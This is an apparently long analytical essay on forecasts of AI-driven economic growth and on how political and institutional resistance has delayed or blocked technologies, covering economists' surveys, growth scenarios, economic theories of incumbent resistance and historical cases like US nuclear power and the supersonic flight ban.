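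Karger and colleagues add that two people could both answer for "rapid" progress while picturing quite different machines. But some evidence supports them. A second panel answered a shorter version of the survey in February 2026. Its median economist gave rapid progress a 20 percent chance, twice the figure in the main survey, yet predicted slightly lower growth in that scenario for 2025–2029 (3.0 percent instead of 3.3).

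The two conclusions are compatible if they describe different groups. Cunningham's table includes many people in the AI industry, where predictions of double-digit growth are common, according to Moll and Imas. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has spoken of 10 to 15 percent a year. Sholto Douglas, a researcher there, has advised people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s, which Moll and Imas read as growth of 100 percent a year. Much of the gap between Douglas and a typical economist may well concern AI itself. Economists mostly expect modest effects even from very capable machines, and they disagree with each other about how the economy absorbs them. Karger and colleagues list regulatory and institutional responses among the points of disagreement, along with the speed of diffusion, the creation of new jobs and the lag before productivity rises. They don't say how much of the disagreement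 each accounts for.

### Scenarios written by people who expect fast growth

Because a scenario describes specific events, readers can see whether it includes resistance. In the two best-known scenarios, resistance occurs but fails.

In the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner writes that the decade ahead "could see economic growth rates of 30%/year and beyond", a prediction that Moll and Imas cite. He immediately adds that rules may require lawyers and doctors to be human even if AI does the work better, and that society may resist the spread of robot factories, which would hold down the GDP figures. But he expects an industrial explosion wherever people remove such barriers, and thinks military competition might force them to do so.

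Aschenbrenner gives permits more attention in the chapter on computing power. He complains that environmental review and the rules for power lines can stretch a project from a few years to a decade or more, and calls for deregulation so that the United States can build the largest data centres at home. He thus treats resistance as one friction among several and does not estimate how long it would last. The qualification also changes what the 30 percent refers to. If medicine, law and much of manufacturing stay closed to AI for a time, the explosive rate applies to the open sectors, and total output grows more slowly.

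*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published in 2025, is a month-by-month story of how AI might exceed human ability at everything. It includes a protest of 10,000 people in Washington as AI begins to take jobs. In one of its two endings, a superintelligent system advises the government and manages job losses so well that people are glad to be replaced. AI officials speed new medicines through the US Food and Drug Administration. The American and Chinese governments set up special economic zones where robot factories can expand without the usual permits.

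*AI 2027* accounts for resistance by assuming that special zones get around it. This is plausible for factories, since a zone changes the default rule in one place and leaves it alone elsewhere. A zone does less for services that people use where they live, such as medical consultations. The scenario also requires the president and the legislature to want the zones and to trust the system that recommends them. A forecast that uses the scenario's growth should treat this political cooperation as a separate assumption with its own probability.

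### The Clancy and Besiroglu debate

The fullest exchange on the subject is a 2023 debate in Asterisk between Matt Clancy, an economist who studies innovation, and Tamay Besiroglu, later a co-author of *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*. They asked what would happen if AI could do most or all of the tasks people do now. They defined explosive growth as income per person growing about 20 percent a year, ten times the rate of the past century, for at least ten years. Besiroglu put the chance of this at 65 percent and Clancy at 10 to 20 percent.

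Clancy's case rests on what he calls "a billion little bottlenecks". Robots may be hard to build, some jobs leave no data for a machine to learn from, crops and clinical trials take time, and audiences may want human performers. Regulation is another bottleneck. In much of the United States, a carmaker has to sell through a dealer, a builder needs planning permission and environmental assessments, a drug company must run trials for the FDA, and many services, from accounting to plumbing, require a licence. Clancy expects governments to adapt these rules to AI eventually, but through "the slow and messy world of democratic policymaking".

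This argument does not require any single bottleneck to be decisive. Some sectors will face legal obstacles, others physical ones, and a few none. The unobstructed sectors may grow explosively, but by Baumol's argument, spending would then shift towards sectors that depend on time or human contact and those "best protected by entrenched interest groups". Resistance therefore holds back growth more as AI improves elsewhere.

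Besiroglu accepts that regulation will probably keep AI out of some services, including parts of law and medicine, and says regulation could plausibly hold growth near historical rates. He doubts that it will, because cheaper training makes restrictions hard to enforce and the possible gains give people a strong motive to remove or evade them. He and Erdil later repeated both arguments.

Besiroglu thinks lasting restrictions on AI are less likely because AI could weaken workers' political power. If AI makes human labour nearly worthless, workers lose the leverage that comes from being needed. Besiroglu suggests that AI could also automate the suppression of protest, and that owners could put data centres far from the cities where people might sabotage them. Those who profit from AI might then write the rules, a prospect Besiroglu regrets.

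The most useful point in the exchange is Clancy's reply that these political arguments all assume AI is already extremely powerful. If other bottlenecks prevent that, the gains will be smaller, the motive to change the rules will be weaker, and the workers will still be needed. This objection applies especially to Besiroglu's last argument, which starts after AI has replaced most labour and so cannot explain how AI gets into the protected occupations. The argument from incentives holds up better, because AI could produce large profits in unprotected industries first, and the companies that earn them could spend some of the money on opening up the rest.

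They also differ about how much work people would have to keep doing to prevent explosive growth. Besiroglu estimates that even if AI can never do a quarter of all tasks, automating the rest could raise output 10-fold to 100-fold. He concludes that growth would still be explosive if the change took decades, and that a sceptic must show it would take something like a century. Simple compounding suggests a shorter limit. Growth reaches Besiroglu's threshold of 20 percent a year only if a tenfold rise takes less than 13 years, or a hundredfold rise less than about 25. Resistance that stretched the change from 15 years to 40 would therefore keep growth below that threshold, even if it eventually failed.

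By the end of the debate, Besiroglu widens his estimate to between 25 and 75 percent and says of regulation that "there are many unknowns". Both debaters treat resistance as one friction among several. Clancy thinks it adds to the others, while Besiroglu thinks enough money will gradually weaken it.

### Sceptics who blame institutions

The economist Eli Dourado gives regulation a much larger role. In the 2023 essay *Heretical thoughts on AI*, Dourado asks whether AI might change daily life as the internet did and still do little for productivity. Dourado thinks better software will not do much for four large sectors (housing, energy, transport and health) as long as zoning, environmental review, safety approval and medical rules decide what people may build or sell. The essay explicitly treats resistance as a cause of slow growth, and this resistance requires no backlash against AI because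 the rules are already in force.

Dourado's argument is about where the growth would have to come from. Suppose the four sectors make up 40 percent of spending and keep growing at 2 percent a year while AI lifts growth in everything else to 10 percent. Total growth is then 6.8 percent at first, and it falls as spending shifts towards the slow sectors. Even the initial rate is far below explosive growth, but it is more than three times the usual American rate. The argument is therefore much stronger against forecasts of 30 percent growth than against forecasts of 5 percent. Dourado also groups rules that protect incumbents with rules that protect neighbours or patients, though the two kinds may not be equally easy to change.

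Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, attribute the delay mainly to organisations. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argued that AI would spread over decades because people and institutions can change only so fast. In November 2026 they and Rishi Bommasani restated the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They now call AI transformative, expect its abilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. But they still think the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability.

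Resistance is at most one part of that change. A hospital may need years to rearrange its staff, records and responsibilities around a diagnostic system, even if no law forbids it and no doctor opposes it. In that case, repealing a licensing rule would speed up adoption much less than Dourado's argument implies. A forecaster who cites Dourado should therefore raise the growth estimate if a country reforms its permits, whereas one who relies on Kapoor and Narayanan has less reason to do so. All three call for institutional reform, so they evidently don't regard the pace of change as fixed.

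### Sceptics who rely on economics

Other sceptics rely little on politics. Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth* quotes the economist Samuel Hammond as saying that merely keeping a leading economy growing at about 3 percent is a "herculean task", which should make much higher rates look less plausible. The Foundation for American Innovation cites the historian Ian Morris, who points out that another century of growth at 3.5 percent would make the world economy some 30 times larger, more than present kinds of resources could support. Incumbents do not appear in either argument, and both would be just as strong without veto points.

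Moll and Imas offer the most systematic case of this type. They are no sceptics about the technology, and believe that an explosion in AI's capabilities is already under way. Their claim is that double-digit growth in the next 10 to 15 years requires five assumptions to hold together:

1. Automation is fast and covers the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things that machines produce, and not on goods that still need human work or scarce materials.
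3. Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI does not cause cyber incidents that destroy economic value.
5. AI automates research and so makes technology advance explosively.

None of the five assumptions, as stated, refers to law or politics. But if the law reserved some tasks for people, the first assumption would fail, because automation would no longer cover the whole economy. The second would be weaker, because spending would drift towards the reserved tasks. A forecaster who accepts the list should therefore put resistance under the first assumption, since adding a sixth would count the same delay twice.

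The five conditions that must hold at once are probably not independent. Automated research would speed up automation elsewhere, and a government determined to have fast growth might remove several obstacles together. Treating the conditions as independent can therefore make the outcome look too unlikely. If each had an 80 percent chance, for example, that assumption would imply that all five hold only about a third of the time.

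Moll and Imas suggest annual growth of 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline, though they decline to call it a forecast. That is roughly twice the 2.5 percent that the median economist in the survey expects. Over 15 years, their baseline would roughly double an economy, while 2.5 percent growth would enlarge it by 45 percent. Sceptics of explosive growth can therefore disagree with each other by more than a third of a country's income.

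Moll has also bet on the question. Under the terms of *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen win if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, US output per person, adjusted for inflation, is at least 15 percent above its previous peak, which must be at least a year old. Otherwise Moll and Andrew Ho win. The side that expects fast growth has staked $60,000 against $240,000, so it breaks even on average if its chance of winning is 20 percent.

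Those odds imply a much higher chance of very fast growth than the survey does. The median economist surveyed gave only a 10 percent chance that growth would exceed 5 percent a year in the late 2040s. The comparison is loose, because the survey asked about average growth in total output over five years, while a single exceptional year would be enough for the bet, even if growth fell back afterwards.

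Political resistance could decide the bet without either side having argued about it. Only American output counts, so a boom in a more permissive country would not help MacAskill's side. And if licensing fights and slow permits delayed the first year of 15 percent growth from 2033 to 2036, Moll and Ho would win even though MacAskill's side had been right about the technology.

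## When incumbents resist a technology and when they succeed

Nearly every labour-saving technology leaves somebody worse off, but most spread anyway. Economists disagree about whether the losers who manage to stop one succeed mainly through good organisation, a majority of votes, control over an industry's labour or a hold on political office. Their theories imply delays of different lengths, from the few years that a lobbying campaign might delay a technology to the full careers of everyone who learned the old method.

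### Small groups with a lot to lose

Stigler explained why voters overlook a rule that costs each of them little. The economist Mancur Olson had already argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that people with a common interest often fail to fight for it because each is tempted to leave the work to others. A successful campaign helps every member of the group, including those who contributed nothing.

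Suppose a rule is worth $50 million a year to an industry, and defending it costs $1 million. If five firms share the benefit equally, each gains $10 million, and any one of them would pay the whole cost. If 50,000 self-employed people share it, each gains $1,000, and nobody has a reason to pay that cost alone. A large group can solve this problem only by rewarding members who contribute or punishing those who don't. A union can do so where workers must join to get a job, and a professional body can do so where practitioners need membership to get a licence or insurance.

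In Olson's theory, incumbents are most likely to block a technology when they are few or already belong to an organisation that can make them contribute, and when the harm from blocking it is spread thinly across everyone else. Freelance translators should therefore be much weaker opponents of AI than doctors, even if they lose a larger share of their income.

In *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982), Olson added that such groups take a long time to form and rarely disband, so they accumulate in countries with long periods of stable government. He used this to explain why West Germany and Japan, where dictatorship and defeat had destroyed many of these groups, grew faster than Britain after 1945. Both countries were also rebuilding and catching up, so the comparison is weak evidence. Olson made an exception for very broad organisations. A union with half the workforce bears roughly half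 the cost of slower growth, so it has good reason to accept new machines, while a union with 1 percent of the workforce bears only about 1 percent of that cost.

### Voters with old skills

Voting takes little effort, so even a large and badly organised group can win a vote. Krusell and Rios-Rull (1992), in *Choosing Not To Grow*, model an economy in which some people's skills are valuable only alongside resources that growth would draw into new activities. These people lose if the economy grows, and if there are enough of them, they vote in policies that stop growth.

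Imagine 100 voters, of whom 55 have an old skill and would each lose $10,000 from a new technology, while 45 would each gain $20,000. The technology would bring $900,000 in gains and $550,000 in losses, but a ban passes by 55 votes to 45. The winners could defeat the ban by paying six of the losers slightly more than $10,000 each, about $60,000 in total. Krusell and Ríos-Rull's result therefore depends on assuming that people cannot trade votes.

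*Vested Interests in a Positive Theory of Stagnation and Growth* (Krusell and Ríos-Rull, 1996) models how resistance changes over time. In the model, people who have invested in one technology have enough influence to get its successor prohibited until they leave the economy. The people who then introduce the new technology become the next incumbents, which produces a long cycle of stagnation and growth.

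In such a model, a ban's length depends on the size of the majority and on which skill newcomers learn. If the 55 voters with the old skill are spread evenly over a 40-year career and all their replacements learn a different one, the majority disappears within four years. A majority of 80 would last about 15 years. But a ban also keeps the old skill well paid, so young people may keep learning it, in which case retirements would not weaken the opposition.

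A majority of this kind is arithmetically possible for AI, since most American workers are in the cognitive occupations that Korinek and colleagues expect to suffer most. But those workers have no skill in common, and many of them would gain from cheaper services in each other's fields. A coalition may not need a majority. In the model in *For Sale* (Bridgman, Livshits and MacGee, 2004), workers with old skills lobby the government for a ban instead of voting for one. With reasonable parameter values, the government still grants substantial protection, in cycles.

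### Control over an industry's labour

Prescott and Parente (1997), in *Monopoly Rights*, ask why poor countries use inferior technologies, and use them badly. In their model, each industry has a coalition of workers or other suppliers that is the only seller of its members' services to firms using a particular production process. The coalition can therefore insist on more people than the job needs. A rival with a better process would not need the coalition, but the coalition can keep it out as long as legal protection makes entering the industry cost more than the better process is worth.

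Prescott and Parente calculate that ending this arrangement could roughly triple output without additional inputs. Earlier studies had estimated that monopoly cost at most a few percent of output. Arnold Harberger, who made one of the first estimates in 1954, said he was amazed at how small it was, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *New and Larger Costs of Monopoly and Tariffs*. Harberger studied how monopoly shifts resources between industries, whereas the newer work studies waste within them.

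A threefold rise spread over 15 years would add about 7.6 percentage points a year to growth, so on this estimate resistance could be the difference between ordinary and very fast growth. But the estimate comes from a model of countries where every industry has such a coalition, so it doesn't show how much the United States would gain by repealing its licensing laws. Kocherlakota (2001), in *Building Blocks for Barriers to Riches*, adds that the theory does not explain why a society would keep such a costly arrangement.

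Such coalitions also need customers who cannot buy elsewhere. Parente calls trade "great for getting rid of these vested interests" in *The Wealth of Nations Depends on How Open They Are*. Trade works better against them in steel than in surgery or court hearings, which people mostly have to get where they live.

### Political losers

Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development*, argue that the groups that block a new technology are those that have political power and expect the technology to take it away. They doubt that lost income explains much, because they see relatively few cases in which people who stood to lose only money blocked a major economic change. Blocking a technology requires power, and a group with power that stood to lose only money could do better by letting the technology in and taxing it.

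Their model has a monopolist who also runs the government and a rival with a better technology. Blocking the rival costs the monopolist an amount C. It preserves the monopolist's profits, P, and gives a probability q of staying in office, which is worth R. Blocking is therefore worth qR + P − C. If the monopolist lets the rival in, the profits disappear and the probability of staying in office becomes s, which is no higher than q. A monopolist who does stay in office collects R as before and can also tax the rival, which brings in X. Letting the rival in is therefore worth s(R + X). The monopolist blocks if

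(q − s)R + P − sX > C.

The first term is the expected loss of power, the second is the lost profits, and the third is the expected tax revenue. Suppose P is 10, C is 5, and q is 0.9.

| Situation | R | X | s | Left side | Blocks (C = 5)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power is secure | 50 | 15 | 0.9 | −3.5 | No |
| The technology threatens power | 50 | 15 | 0.6 | 16 | Yes |
| Same threat, much better technology | 50 | 40 | 0.6 | 1 | No |
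| No office to lose and no power to tax | 0 | 0 | any | 10 | Yes |

The monopolist loses the same profits in the first two rows, so the decision differs only because of the threat to power. With the first row's values for R and X, the monopolist blocks whenever the chance of staying in office falls below about 77 percent. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that the landed elites of Russia and Austria-Hungary resisted industry and railways because they faced such a threat to their power, while those of Britain and Germany did not resist, though they call the explanation speculative.

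The fourth row matters most for professions. A licensing board can keep AI out of a field but cannot tax the companies that make it, so it has nothing to gain by letting AI in, and lost income is enough reason to block it. Acemoglu and Robinson mention limits on the power to tax but play them down, arguing that a group strong enough to block a technology should be strong enough to win compensation afterwards. This is plausible for a ruling elite but much less so for a board that can only refuse licences. Even a group that can tax may prefer its old profits. In the model, if buyers cut their purchases by 2 percent for each 1 percent rise in price, the tax is worth more than the profits only when the new technology is more than twice as productive as the old.

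The theory also casts doubt on one of Besiroglu's arguments in the Asterisk debate, that AI will reduce workers' political power by making their labour unnecessary. Workers who expect this are political losers in Acemoglu and Robinson's sense, and their best time to block AI is before they lose that power.

### A test on two centuries of technologies

The evidence for these theories was mostly anecdotal until *Lobbies and Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2006) tested the effect of lobbying on 20 technologies, from ring spindles to mobile phones, in 23 rich countries between 1788 and 2001. The paper had no direct measure of lobbying, so it inferred the effect from the pattern of diffusion.

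In one model of lobbying, the producers of an old technology pay politicians to regulate a new one. They have a head start because they can do this before the new technology exists. But the payment is wasted if the new technology is so good that customers choose it anyway. If returns to inputs diminish at a moderate rate, a regulation that doubles the new technology's costs fails when the technology yields at least 41 percent more output from the same inputs. Politicians also demand more money where courts punish bribery and voters punish bad laws. Institutions that make lobbying easy should therefore slow technologies that are only somewhat better than what they replace, but have no effect on those that are much better.

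Comin and Hobijn sort technologies by whether they had a close predecessor to compete with. The telegraph cut the time to send a page from Chicago to New York from ten days to five minutes, so they treat it as having none. The telephone was less than three times as fast as the telegraph at typical tasks, so they treat the telegraph as its close predecessor. They test whether four features of government matter more for the technologies with a close predecessor: how democratic the country is, whether the army rules it, how well its courts work and how freely its legislature can act. Because they compare technologies within the same set of countries, poverty or generally bad government cannot explain the result unless it holds back one group of technologies more than the other.

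As expected, technologies with a close predecessor spread more slowly under military rule, weak courts, limited democracy and powerful legislatures. Comin and Hobijn conclude that lobbying accounts for about half the variation in how far these technologies had spread, after allowing for each technology's usual path. They get that share by comparing a "dispersion" of 0.46 with a variance of 0.9. If the 0.46 is a standard deviation, the share is only about a quarter. Their 2009 published version reports the same pattern across the four features.

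Comin and Hobijn's study has several weaknesses. Its measure of how well courts work dates from 1980–83 but is applied to two centuries, and the measure's effect disappears in some of the checks. When Comin and Hobijn use only changes over time within countries, the effects of democracy and military rule fall by about half and lose statistical significance in the main classification, though the effect of powerful legislatures survives. Classifying the technologies also takes judgement. Rail freight, for example, has a close predecessor only in countries with canals. Finally, the technologies eventually spread in all the countries studied, so the sample cannot show how often resistance blocks a technology permanently, and the model assumes that it never does.

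The finding about powerful legislatures may not apply to AI, because Comin and Hobijn's model assumes that a technology is allowed by default and that incumbents have to lobby for a new restriction. A legislature that faces few constraints can grant one more easily. Where a technology is prohibited by default, such a legislature could also repeal the prohibition more easily, so the finding could reverse. The model also doesn't cover outright bans, because it treats regulation as an added cost that a good enough technology can absorb.

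Studies of recent automation mostly measure how affected workers vote, not whether they succeed in stopping machines. Carl Benedikt Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen found in *Political Machinery* (2018) that Donald Trump gained more support in 2016 in the American labour markets most exposed to industrial robots. They calculate that Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin would have gone to Hillary Clinton if robot use had not grown in the preceding years. This is evidence that anger over automation can decide an election. But the new government put tariffs on imports and did not restrict robots, so voters' anger does not necessarily lead to limits on the technology that displaced them.

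### Why winners rarely buy off losers

If a technology creates more wealth than it destroys, the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. Comin and Hobijn note that a newcomer could in principle pay the old producers not to lobby, to society's benefit, but they think such a contract would be hard to enforce.

The difficulty is that the losers give up their power to block the technology when it arrives, while the compensation comes later, when they can no longer insist on it. Suppose a worker would lose $30,000 a year for ten years and the government offers $40,000 a year in return. If the worker thinks there is a 7 percent chance each year that a later government will cancel the scheme for good, the expected payments come to about $295,000, which is less than the $300,000 loss, so it is sensible to refuse the offer.

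The economists whom Karger and colleagues surveyed doubted that even a retraining programme would soon become law. The much larger transfers in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario would have to become law and then remain in place through many elections.

Kocherlakota identifies an obstacle that arises even when everyone keeps their promises. A state that cannot monitor incomes cannot easily tax them, so the only way to move money from one group to another is to charge the first group high prices. High prices reduce the number of buyers, and a new technology may then not be worth its fixed cost. Suppose a new process costs $1,000 to introduce and saves $30 on each unit. It pays for itself if 50 people buy the product, but not if the owners raise the price until only 30 do. The more unequally a society divides its gains, the more it relies on such prices and the less likely it is to adopt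 new technology. In Kocherlakota's model, a monopoly owned by a small minority rejects a better technology that a monopoly owned by everyone would adopt.

Rich countries can tax incomes, so this obstacle should be less serious there than the problem of trust. The result about ownership suggests a partial solution to both. Losers who receive shares in the new business, or cash in advance, do not have to rely on a future government to compensate them. This is most practical when the losers are few and easy to identify, and much harder when AI affects a little of everyone's work and nobody can tell in advance who will lose a job.

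### When delay is efficient

Delaying the adoption of a technology sometimes makes a society better off. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study a technology that raises growth but may have disastrous uses. If a disaster happens, some industries that have adopted the technology will be unable to stop using it. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely, so society does better to start with the safest industries and add others as confidence grows.

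In their numerical example, the technology has a 20 percent chance of being disastrous, and if it is, the disaster takes 20 years to appear on average. Half of the industries that have adopted it by then cannot stop using it. The damage in each industry is between one and five times what the industry produces with the new technology. After 20 uneventful years, the estimated chance of disaster falls from 20 percent to about 8 percent. If the new technology grows at 2.6 percent a year and the old one at 2 percent, the best plan takes about 40 years to reach full adoption. If the new technology grows at 3.8 percent, it takes almost 60 years.

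In industries where a technology could do more damage than the value it produces, better technology justifies a longer delay, because the damage grows with the technology's capabilities and a short wait gives up little compared with a very valuable distant future. Where the possible damage is smaller than the value produced, better technology justifies less delay.

These long delays depend heavily on the assumptions. In the model, the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so society gives up almost nothing by waiting at first. By Acemoglu and Lensman's formula, even the safest industry should wait about 9 years in the faster case and 18 in the slower. An AI system that is already much better than what it replaces would justify an earlier start. The model also works only when growth is below the 4 percent rate at which people discount the future, so it can't be used to work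 out how fast a society should adopt a technology that brings growth of 10 or 30 percent. And it assumes people learn about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early use might teach society how to use the technology safely, in which case blocking it everywhere would also delay the learning.

Beraja and Zorzi (2024) argue in *Inefficient Automation* that a government that cannot fully make up for displaced workers' lost income should slow automation during the transition, even if the technology poses no risk of disaster and the government does not care about inequality. Workers who lose their jobs to machines earn least in the first years, before they find new occupations, and few can borrow against their later earnings. Firms ignore this when they decide how fast to automate.

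When Beraja and Zorzi fit their model to the American economy since 1980, the best policy is a tax on investment in automation that starts at about 5 percent, peaks at about 7 percent and disappears by year 25. With the tax, automation takes 22 years to reach the halfway point instead of 16. If it proceeds smoothly, 27 percent of the eventual automation would be complete after ten years instead of 35 percent. The displaced workers gain the equivalent of 0.80 percent of their consumption, other workers lose 0.19 percent, and society as a whole gains 0.20 percent. The estimate for society as a whole is fragile, since an earlier draft put it at 4 percent. Beraja and Zorzi also find that the gains from delay are larger if wages diverge faster than they did after 1980, as they might with AI.

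Paying displaced workers directly could achieve the same. Beraja and Zorzi estimate that this would cost about $20,000 per worker in present value, and the total would be far more than the United States budgets for workers displaced by trade.

Neither argument justifies what incumbents usually ask for. Efficient delay is longest where harm would be irreversible or displaced workers have no savings, and it ends when the danger or the transition has passed. Incumbents get delay where they are well organised, which need not be where the danger is greatest, and they have no reason to let it end. A forecaster who thinks some delay is wise should still estimate separately how much delay politics will produce.

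### A checklist

Resistance is more likely to succeed, and to last, when:

- the losers are few, or belong to an organisation that can make its members contribute;
- the law already forbids the new use, so that opponents only have to prevent a change;
- the new method is only moderately better than the old one, or the law bans it outright instead of making it more expensive;
- customers cannot buy the product or service from somewhere with looser rules;
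- the losers can block the technology but cannot tax it, own part of it or trust a promise of compensation;
- young people are still training in the old skill, so opponents who retire are replaced;
- the technology threatens the political position of those who decide whether to allow it.

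## Historical cases of blocked and delayed technologies

Opponents of new technologies have delayed them by anywhere from two years to more than 250 years. Resistance lasted in the first four cases below and failed or only caused a delay in the other four.

| Case | Main opponents | Veto point | How long it held | Where the technology went | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power, United States | Residents, environmental groups, fossil-fuel interests | Federal reactor licence | Since 1978, with two exceptions | France, South Korea, China | Up to $16 billion a year, plus deaths from air pollution |
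| Supersonic flight over land, United States | Residents, environmental groups | Federal ban | Since 1973 | Ocean routes, air forces | No good estimate |
| Genetically modified crops, European Union | Environmental groups, consumers, some governments | EU approval of each crop | Since 1998, with minor exceptions | The Americas | €443–929 million a year |
| Printing in Arabic script, Ottoman Empire | Religious scholars, perhaps scribes | The sultan's permission | About 275 years | Western Europe | No good estimate |
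| Export of textile machinery, England | Textile manufacturers | Act of Parliament, customs | About 70 years on paper | United States, Belgium, France | No good estimate |
| Shipping containers | Dockworkers' unions | Port labour contracts | About two years in London | Rival ports | No good estimate |
| Devices attached to telephones, United States | AT&T | Federally supervised service terms | About 30 years | Private systems | No good estimate |
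| Ride-hailing | Taxi owners and drivers | Taxi licences | Three to seven years in the United States, longer in parts of Europe | More permissive cities | About $6.8 billion a year |

### Nuclear power in the United States

American utilities built reactors quickly in the 1960s and 1970s and then stopped launching new projects. According to AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), only two reactors begun since 1978 have started up, both at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. Every reactor needs a federal licence, issued since the mid-1970s by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The commission could change its safety requirements during construction, so a utility with a permit might still have to redo finished work.

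Coal and gas companies had an interest in stopping nuclear reactors. In *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024) matched fossil-fuel companies' campaign donations to about 37,000 votes that members of Congress cast on nuclear bills between 1979 and 2014. They compared each member's votes with that member's own record at other times. Before the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, members who received more of this money were no less likely to vote for nuclear power. After it, they were less likely to do so, mainly on bills where the vote was close. In Britain, members of Parliament sponsored by miners' unions became much more likely to speak against nuclear power, but no more likely to raise other safety issues.

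The donations need not have caused the votes, because companies may give money to politicians who have already changed their minds. Timing is a bigger problem, because Makarin and colleagues count working reactors, and a reactor that opened in 1985 reflects a decision from the 1970s. By the time of the Chernobyl accident in 1986, American utilities had gone eight years without starting a reactor that they would later finish. Lobbying after 1986 therefore cannot have caused the original halt, though it may have helped prevent a revival. The coal industry also lobbied against nuclear power throughout the 1960s, when the number of reactors was rising steeply.

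An earlier version of the research, *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (Qian 2023), found a larger slowdown in democracies with large fossil-fuel reserves. Energy companies' capture of policy could explain this, but so could the fact that countries with plenty of coal lose less by doing without reactors.

Outsiders probably mattered more at the start. According to *Uranium Triangle* (2022), utilities, the Atomic Energy Commission and a joint congressional committee ran nuclear policy together until new citizens' groups and ambitious politicians broke up the arrangement in the 1970s. This is almost the reverse of Stigler's account of regulation, because the industry lost control of its regulator and got stricter rules as a result. Local politics mattered too. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) reports that states with more environmentalist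 politics had higher construction costs for nuclear plants but not for coal plants.

The rise in costs is harder to interpret, since it could be a separate cause of the halt or the way opponents brought it about. Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, found that the cost of American plants more than doubled each time total capacity doubled. For the containment building, the steel and concrete shell around the reactor, they attribute about 30 percent of the cost increase between 1976 and 2017 to safety inspectors and similar staff slowing work on site. Another 30 percent came from research and design changes, and the remaining 40 percent from worsening performance on site, where crews often lacked tools or materials.

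The 30 percent for safety interference is best read as a minimum for regulation's effect, because companies also changed their designs and procedures to satisfy the NRC. It also covers only one structure, which accounts for 3 to 4 percent of a plant's cost. Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid* blames mostly regulation, and says that many supporters of nuclear power deny this while opponents admit it. Pielke, in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, calls the increase a policy choice, since several other countries avoided it. Utilities also struggled because electricity demand grew more slowly after 1973 than they had expected and high interest rates made long projects very expensive.

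The halt in reactor construction has cost the US fairly little money. AI Impacts estimates that getting another fifth of American electricity from cheaply built reactors would save $16 billion a year if they replaced coal, and almost nothing if they replaced natural gas. Even $16 billion is less than 0.1% of US output. The harm to health is much larger, though estimates of it differ widely. AI Impacts estimates that replacing coal would prevent about 20,000 deaths a year. Makarin and colleagues estimate that Americans have lost 141 million years of life to the halt since Chernobyl, or nearly 4 million a year. If 20,000 annual deaths accounted for that loss, each victim would have lost almost 200 years. The two estimates assume different numbers of missing reactors, but this can hardly explain the gap, and Makarin and colleagues warn against taking their number literally.

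The federal government has recently weakened the veto point. A presidential order of May 2025 required the commission to cut red tape, building on a bipartisan 2024 law (NRC, 2026). In March 2026 the commission approved new licensing rules that suit any type of reactor, so developers of new designs no longer need exemptions from rules written for water-cooled plants, according to the NRC. Officials expect reviews to take 18 months or less and application costs to fall by perhaps half, Nuclear Engineering International reports. Makarin and colleagues put the usual approval time at six to seven years. NRC's *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026), a rule that took effect on 15 May, loosens the procedure for a hearing that the commission must hold even when nobody objects to a reactor.

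Power Magazine's *How Trump’s EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* reports that the results so far include the first construction permit for a commercial advanced reactor, but that a large backlog of rules is unfinished. Faster licensing does not by itself make construction cheaper. If Eash-Gates and colleagues are right about the containment building, much of the excess cost arises on building sites and would remain after the reform.

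### Supersonic flight over land

In 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over the United States to protect people from sonic booms, the thunder-like noise such aircraft make along their flight path. According to the FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), researchers at the time could not say how loud a boom people would accept, so the agency banned the speed rather than limiting the noise. Companies could apply for special authorisations only for research and tests.

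Incumbents were probably not responsible for the US ban on supersonic passenger flights over land. The opponents were mostly people who lived under possible flight paths and the environmental groups that organised them. Boeing, the country's largest maker of ordinary jets, had stood to gain from the technology because it was to build an American supersonic airliner, but Congress had already stopped funding that project in 1971. The British-French Concorde flew passengers across the Atlantic from 1976 to 2003, but it burned several times as much fuel per passenger as a jumbo jet and sold to only two airlines. The ban kept Concorde off routes between American cities, though it would probably have struggled commercially on those as well.

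The ban lasted partly because it prevented people from gathering evidence that might have ended it. The FAA asked for information on supersonic noise standards in 1986, proposed a rule in 1990 and withdrew it in 1994 because it needed more research. With no market over land, manufacturers had little reason to build the quieter aircraft that would have provided the data. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* describes similar loops in nuclear power, where builders get too little practice to learn to build cheaply, and in research on cooling the climate artificially, where critics cite a lack of safety evidence to oppose the experiments that would supply it.

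A presidential order of June 2025 directed the FAA to repeal the ban. The agency now calls it outdated, because pilots can fly in ways that keep the boom from reaching the ground. Its 2026 proposal would allow supersonic flight if the pressure from the boom stays below 0.11 pounds per square foot at the surface, compared with about 2 for Concorde. The public had until 17 August to comment, and the ban was still in force later that month, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). The order also requires final noise standards by June 2027.

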